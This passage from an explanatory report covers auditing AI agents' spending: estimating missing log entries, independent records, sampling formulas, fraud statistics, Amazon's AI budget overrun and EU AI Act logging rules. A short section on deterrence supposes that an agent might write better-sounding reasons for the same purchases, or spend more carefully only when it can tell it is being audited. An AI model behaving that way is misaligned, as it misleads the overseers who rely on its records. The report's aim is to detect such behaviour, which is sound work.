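Suppose a harness logged 3,600 model calls, a gateway logged 3,500, and 3,150 appear in both. The estimated total is 3,600 × 3,500 ÷ 3,150, or 4,000 calls. Together the two logs contain 3,950 different calls, so about 50 are missing from both. This assumes that a call missing from one log is no more likely than any other call to be missing from the second.

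Theodoro's version uses three logs and gives a range that should contain the true number 95% of the time. In simulations of office work, the range contained it 94.8% of the time when records had exact identifiers, and 89.3% when software matched records by the action's effect. In simulations of infrastructure work, matching by effect lowered the figure from 94.6% to 40.1%. This method can pair records of two different actions that did the same thing, such as two orders for the same file.

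In a live test in which logging components really failed, the range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons, and counting them as failures gives 269 of 300. The method depended on a record of the system's final state, without which the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. For spending, the nearest equivalents are a bank balance, a list of running servers or the files in a folder. Checking these is like a shop counting its stock instead of relying on its sales records.

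The estimate can also be badly wrong without any warning. When an agent ran many actions through a single script and no log listed them separately, the range was right 75.9% of the time. When logs lost 12 actions in a row, it was right 55.9% of the time, although a wider range corrected most of that. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing calls, not their cost. Fifty missing calls might have cost 50 cents or $5,000, so the method is better for deciding whether to trust a log than for working out a bill.

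If every action passes through one point, numbering the actions there is simpler. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes witnesses outside the agent that number each message and tool call on a channel, so that a missing record leaves a visible gap. This works only on channels the witnesses monitor. In one of Theodoro's simulations, when 5% of actions bypassed the numbering point, the range based on the numbers was almost never right.

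### Second writers for credentials and quota

Card issuers and sellers keep records of payments for their own reasons. The firm usually has to arrange for something other than the agent to record the use of credentials and quota before the agent starts work.

For the storage credential, the authorization server and the storage service can each provide some of the records to check against. The firm compares the server's list of issued tokens with the agent's key register to find any token the agent didn't log. It then compares the 310 logged uses with the storage service's access log. If the service shows 325 uses under the login "reports", which the nightly backup also uses, nobody can tell who made the other 15, as with the fourth email. A separate login for each agent avoids this.

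A service such as *aiAuthZ* can also keep a record separate from the agent's. It runs on a different machine from the agent, keeps the keys there, and logs every login attempt and every decision about tool use. An entry can show that *aiAuthZ* allowed a request, but the firm still needs the storage service's log to find out whether the agent opened the file.

For quota use, the best second record often comes from a gateway that counts calls on their way to the provider. Dai and colleagues' gateway typically added about a millisecond per call. In the GPT-5.5 runs, they also blocked every other route out of the harness's environment; otherwise, a script could have bypassed the gateway.

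Token counts offer another check. *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, saves the provider's token count with each reply. At 7,500 tokens a call, the rent agent's log would show 30 million tokens for the day, while the provider's account page would show about 31.1 million because it includes the 150 missing calls. Agreement between the two figures wouldn't prove much if the harness, which wrote the first, could also edit the second.

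A small program that the agent can't reach could also save the provider's hourly count just before each reset. If nobody saves it and the provider keeps no history, nobody will be able to settle a claim about who used up the quota at half past ten.

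## Auditing afterwards, and what follows from a bad finding

Somebody found the second rent file during reconciliation by comparing every charge with the log. But reconciliation can't show whether the first file was worth buying. The records all show that the agent paid $120 for it, but the firm may already have had the same data on a server. In expense reporting, the auditor handles questions like this.

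### How expense fraud comes to light

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Expense reimbursement fraud appeared in 306 of them, or 13%. Staff passed off private costs as business ones, inflated real costs, invented others, or claimed the same cost twice.

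The median loss was $36,000. The typical scheme ran for 18 months before anyone caught it, compared with 12 months for all frauds, and only financial statement fraud lasted longer. The losses build up slowly, at about $1,900 a month, and small false claims are easy to miss among honest ones. The figures cover only detected frauds, so they don't show how many escape notice.

Tips exposed 43% of all the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15% and management review 13%. An agent has no coworker sitting nearby who might notice suspicious expenses. The people best placed to notice its mistakes are often outsiders, like the DN42 administrators, or staff whose own work suffers, like whoever was waiting for the 500 invoices, and they need to know whom to tell.

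Rotating jobs or making staff take holidays is one of the less common controls, but it has a good counterpart for agents. Organisations that did either had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 at those that didn't. One likely reason is that a stand-in sees the work with fresh eyes. The property firm could give the rent agent's job to a differently configured agent for a week and compare the bills.

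### Random samples, thresholds and flags

Auditors usually combine several ways of choosing what to examine. They take a random sample, which gives every item the same chance of selection, so nobody can predict which items will go unexamined. They also set a threshold and examine every item above it. Finally, they use risk flags to find items with suspicious features, such as a new payee, two identical amounts on one day, or a charge just below the approval limit.

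For a random sample, the chance of finding at least one error depends on the share of entries that are wrong (p) and the number examined (n):

> chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of entries are wrong, each draw has a 99% chance of landing on a sound one, and 299 draws in a row will all do so only about 5% of the time. An auditor who wants 95% confidence therefore needs 299 entries. The number rises quickly as errors become rarer:

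| Share of entries with an error | Entries needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures hardly depend on the size of the log, provided it is much larger than the sample. But they assume that the auditor recognises an error on sight. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 caught only 49% of the altered records. An auditor who misses half the errors needs to check about 600 entries instead of 299.

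Random sampling also gives every entry the same chance of selection, which suits the rent job badly. Its log has 4,311 entries, so a sample of 299 has only a 7% chance of including the $120 dataset, which accounts for three-quarters of the spending. Auditors can instead sample by dollar, giving each dollar the same chance of selection and examining the entry it belongs to. A single draw from the $160 in the log then has a 75% chance of selecting the dataset, and two draws have a 94% chance.

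The auditor should draw a sample from the card statement too, because the duplicate order isn't in the log at all.

### A hundred entries with the same mistake

Employees who fill in their own expense reports make mostly unrelated mistakes, such as mistyping a date or forgetting a receipt. But copies of an agent share a model, instructions, tools and perhaps a table of prices, so if one misreads a licence, the others probably will too.

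Suppose a firm's agents complete 100 runs of 100 entries each. In one run, a wrong setting makes the agent order the ten-user licence every time, so all 100 of its entries are wrong, or 1% of the total. If the auditor draws 299 entries at random from all 10,000, the formula still works, because random selection keeps the draws independent no matter how the errors are arranged.

But auditors may prefer to read whole runs, since an agent's purchase is hard to judge without the steps around it. Three runs also contain 300 entries, yet they have only a 3% chance of including the faulty one. Statisticians adjust for this with a measure of how alike the entries within a run are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together):

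> effective sample = entries examined ÷ (1 + (entries per run − 1) × similarity)

With a similarity of 1, the 300 entries count as 3. Even with a similarity of 0.1, they count as about 28.

An auditor does better to take a few entries from every run and read more of a run only when something looks odd. In this example, checking one entry from each run would certainly expose the fault and require a third of the reading.

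Errors cluster in time as well. An employee who was careful in March is likely to be careful in April, but an agent can change overnight when its provider updates the model or somebody edits its instructions. A clean sample from before the change is very weak evidence that later entries are correct, so auditors need a new sample after each change.

Clustering does make a finding more useful. An auditor who finds one wrong taxi fare then checks that employee's other claims. If an agent bought the wrong licence, the auditor can use software to pull up every order that any copy of the agent placed with the same settings, and probably find most of the errors in an afternoon.

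### Checking every entry

Software doesn't need to sample when it can test the whole log against fixed rules. Those rules cover only part of what an auditor wants to know:

| Software can check | Somebody has to judge |
|---|---|
| The amount is within the grant | Whether the file was worth $120 |
| The payee is on the approved list | Whether another seller had better data |
| The grant came before the order | Whether the manager understood what it allowed |
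| Quantity times unit price equals the amount | Whether the job needed 4,000 model calls |
| No two orders are identical | Whether a second order was intentional |

The DN42 agent's servers could have passed most checks of the kind on the left, because the agent's key allowed it to start them and AWS was the expected payee. The mistake was thinking that the scan needed them.

Once every entry is checked against the rules, the auditor can use the whole sample for questions of judgement. Some of the sample should still come from entries that passed every rule, because a badly written rule misses the same error each time.

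False alarms become the larger problem. If software wrongly flags 1% of correct entries, the rent job alone produces about 43 false alarms, and a single real error would be one flag among 44. A clerk who clears dozens of harmless flags a day may start to click through them without reading, as users do with approval requests. Ranking flags by the money at stake and grouping those that share a cause would help.

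### AI systems as auditors

Vendors now offer AI systems that audit expenses. PYMNTS's *How AI Agents Are Automating Expense Reports and Saving Travelers Time* (2026) relays the case made by Navan, which sells travel and expense software. Navan says manual audits review a sample of claims, while AI auditors like its own check every claim in real time for fake receipts, duplicates and policy breaches. It also cites a 2025 study by the research firm Forrester, in which finance teams at Navan's customers spent 40% less time on auditing and reconciliation.

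That figure measures time, and a team can save time by missing errors. To judge the auditor, a buyer would need to know how many planted errors it caught and how many honest claims it flagged, preferably from a source other than the vendor. Navan's figures also cover employees' claims, which usually come with a receipt and a familiar kind of purpose, while an agent's 2,000th model call has neither.

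An AI auditor costs money. If it makes a one-cent model call to review each of the rent agent's one-cent calls, that part of the bill doubles. Fixed rules can check amounts and payees far more cheaply, so the firm could reserve the model for purchases, new commitments and anything the rules flag. The auditing model should also differ from the one that did the buying.

### How often to look: Amazon's $1.8 million

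On 30 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon staff had found AI projects running far over budget. According to OODA Loop's account of the report, *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects*, senior engineers told a staff meeting that moving tasks from conventional programming to AI models had led to "unplanned" spending, and one senior employee said it was hard to work out what anything involving AI cost.

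The worst project used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match author details with product listings. TechSpot reports that it cost $1.8 million, 860% over the original budget, and that the system failed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that nobody noticed the overspending for nearly five months.

An overrun of 860% implies a budget of about $187,500. If the spending was steady over 150 days, it came to $12,000 a day and passed the budget on day 16. How much a review would have saved depends on how soon the next one came:

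| Interval between reviews | First review after the budget ran out | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Day 16 | $192,000 |
| Week | Day 21 | $252,000 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $360,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $1,080,000 |
| No review | Day 150 | $1,800,000 |

The real spending was probably less even, but a weekly look at one number would very likely have saved more than a million dollars. Daily reviews would have saved another $60,000, which is still worth a few minutes a day. For a job that costs $40 they would be absurd. A firm can set the interval by deciding how much it is willing to lose:

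> longest interval = acceptable loss ÷ spending rate

If spending runs at $12,000 a day and the firm can accept a loss of $20,000, it should audit every 40 hours. With the same acceptable loss, the accounting agent that spent $50,000 in an hour would need an audit every 24 minutes. A person can't keep up with that, so that agent needs a hard spending cap.

A budget check would have caught the overspending but not necessarily the failure. If the project had stayed within $187,500 but matched the authors badly, its cost report would have looked fine. The reviewer should also see the number of correct matches, checked on a sample, and the cost per correct match. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* argues that cost controls sold by Amazon's own cloud division, such as caching, batch pricing and cheaper models, would have caught the problem. Those controls would have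 reduced the money lost, but a low price per call doesn't show whether the answers are right.

TechSpot reported that engineers said the problem went beyond one project. PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* mentions another overrun, of about $541,000, on a project to build financial auditing tools. Amazon told PYMNTS that these were "small, isolated examples" and that it was unfair to present them as normal, but that response doesn't dispute the figures. Amazon's engineers are now building automatic guardrails.

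Futurism repeats a consultant's claim that a company spent $500 million in one month after failing to set limits on its employees' use of Claude. This more extreme story deserves less weight because neither the company nor any document confirms it.

### What deters an employee

Audits of people work partly because people expect them. An employee who weighs up a false claim has to consider the chance of an audit and what would follow, and the audit deters the claim if

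> audit rate × penalty > gain

Suppose an employee invents $200 of taxi fares and the firm audits 5% of claims. To deter him, the penalty has to be worse for him than losing $4,000. Refusing to pay the claim doesn't deter him, because he never spent the $200. The prospect of losing his job usually does. ACFE found that employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators in its cases.

Refused reimbursement works better against extravagance, such as a $900 hotel suite, because the employee has really spent the money.

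Organisations with surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and caught frauds after 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months for those without. Unpredictable audits may make people more careful, or they may only find frauds sooner. Firms that hold them probably also have other good controls. The data doesn't include frauds that the audits deterred altogether.

Both sides of the inequality are usually zero for an agent, because it doesn't profit from a bad purchase and has no job to lose. When it overspends, the cause is more likely to be a software loop, a misjudged task or an attacker's instructions than self-interest. An attacker does gain, but an audit of the agent rarely reaches them.

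A warning might still affect what an agent does, because anything in its instructions can affect what the model writes. There seems to be no direct evidence that agents spend more carefully when they expect an audit. The APEX experiment doesn't provide any, since the experimenters fixed the number of requests in advance.

A firm could test this itself by running the same jobs many times, with and without a line saying that an auditor will review every purchase. It should count unnecessary spending from outside records, not the agent's log, because the warning may lead the model to write better reasons for the same purchases. It should also run some jobs where the agent can tell that nobody will check. If unnecessary spending rises in those jobs, audited runs make the agent look more careful than it is, and the firm needs audits that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary work.

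### What replaces dismissal

ACFE reports that 80% of the organisations changed their anti-fraud controls after a case. They changed management review most often, with 40% of them modifying it and 37% introducing it for the first time. When a bad finding concerns an AI agent, changing the controls is nearly the only response available to the firm.

| Remedy | When it fits | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
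| Revoke the credential or narrow the grant | The agent could reach more than it needed | Running commitments still need someone to end them |
| Change instructions, tools or caps | The same mistake could happen again | The change may cause new mistakes in every copy |
| Retrain or replace the model | The fault persists under different instructions | Only the model's developer can retrain it |
| Ask for a refund | The seller or provider charged wrongly, or may be generous | Often the other side's choice |
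| Charge the responsible team | The team chose the settings | The team may hide problems |
| Charge the operator or vendor | A contract makes them pay | The firm needs records they didn't write |

Unlike dismissing an employee, changing an agent's configuration affects every copy at once. A faulty change would also reach every copy, so the firm should rerun the failed job several times under both the old and new settings before relying on the fix. For the duplicate rent file, the firm can test the fix by cutting the connection just after the order and checking whether the retry buys a second file.

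Refunds are unpredictable. AWS waived most of the DN42 operator's bill, while OpenAI gave the Codex developer nothing.

Charging a team restores some of the deterrence, since its members can respond to the charge. If the $121.50 that the rent agent left out of its log comes out of the data team's budget, the team leader has a reason to fix the retries. But too harsh a charge would encourage the team to keep quiet, which matters when tips are the main way frauds are discovered. A reasonable compromise is to charge the team for losses that an available cap would have prevented, and waive part of the charge if the team reports the problem itself.

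According to 404 Media, some companies alarmed by their AI bills have cut off access to some models altogether, and Adobe is ending unlimited access to Claude. These measures limit total spending, but they also restrict employees whose use was worthwhile.

Someone needs the authority to apply these remedies. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says that a company's evidence of human oversight should include a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the event that triggers intervention and the route for escalation. For the rent job, one sentence could state that Ruth's manager may revoke any grant, must do so after a duplicate order, and reports losses above $100 to the finance director. If the records aren't enough to judge a charge, the manager should fix the records before blaming anyone.

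### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems the act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems after release and in use.

Article 12 sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Logs for those systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention prices, payees or grants. As Zhao notes, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

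*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reads the article more strictly, arguing that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. That is a good reason to record who approved what, though the article's wording doesn't require it.

Zhao summarises part of Article 14, on human oversight, as requiring that overseers can understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article doesn't require a person to approve each purchase, and a manager who approves 4,000 in a row would be providing poor oversight.

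*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the company that provides a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system, and requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

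None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | Employment decisions, credit scoring, insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products (Annex I) | Lifts, toys, vehicles | 2 August 2028 |

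The examples come from Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market before the date the rules apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents change often, so whether one is covered may depend on whether a new model or set of tools counts as a significant design change.

The rent agent probably isn't covered, because comparing rents isn't on the list. If the firm also had it assess whether applicants could afford the rent, it might come under credit scoring. An AI system that audits the staff's expense claims is more likely to be covered than the agent that spends the money. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the employment category includes monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour, and that it extends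 to freelancers. Some lower-risk systems are exempt, but Faegre Drinker, another law firm, warns that the exemption doesn't apply to a system that profiles people, for instance by scoring their reliability.

### How long to keep the log

Six months is a short time to keep a spending record. The typical expense fraud in ACFE's cases lasted 18 months, so a firm that deleted entries after six months would have lost the first 12 months of records by the time it noticed. US taxpayers generally keep the records that support a deduction for three years.

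Keeping everything for three years also creates a privacy risk. Besides tenants' details, the rent agent's full log records what Ruth asked for, when, and anything she pasted into the chat, so a firm auditing its agent could end up with a detailed file on its analyst. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and EU data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Employers must also tell affected staff before using a high-risk system at work.

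The firm can avoid much of this conflict by keeping different fields for different periods. It could keep amounts, payees, grant numbers and order numbers for three years, and delete prompts, web pages and full arguments after six months unless somebody has opened a dispute. Few people outside the audit team need to see the second group.

Deleting sensitive text from an entry would break the hash chain, because the chain breaks if an entry's contents change. To avoid this, the software can keep the text outside the chain and include only its hash. Someone could still work out a name or an income from its hash by trying likely values, so the software should add a long random number to each text before hashing it. If the firm later deletes both the text and the random number, the chain still verifies, and nobody can work out the text from the remaining hash.
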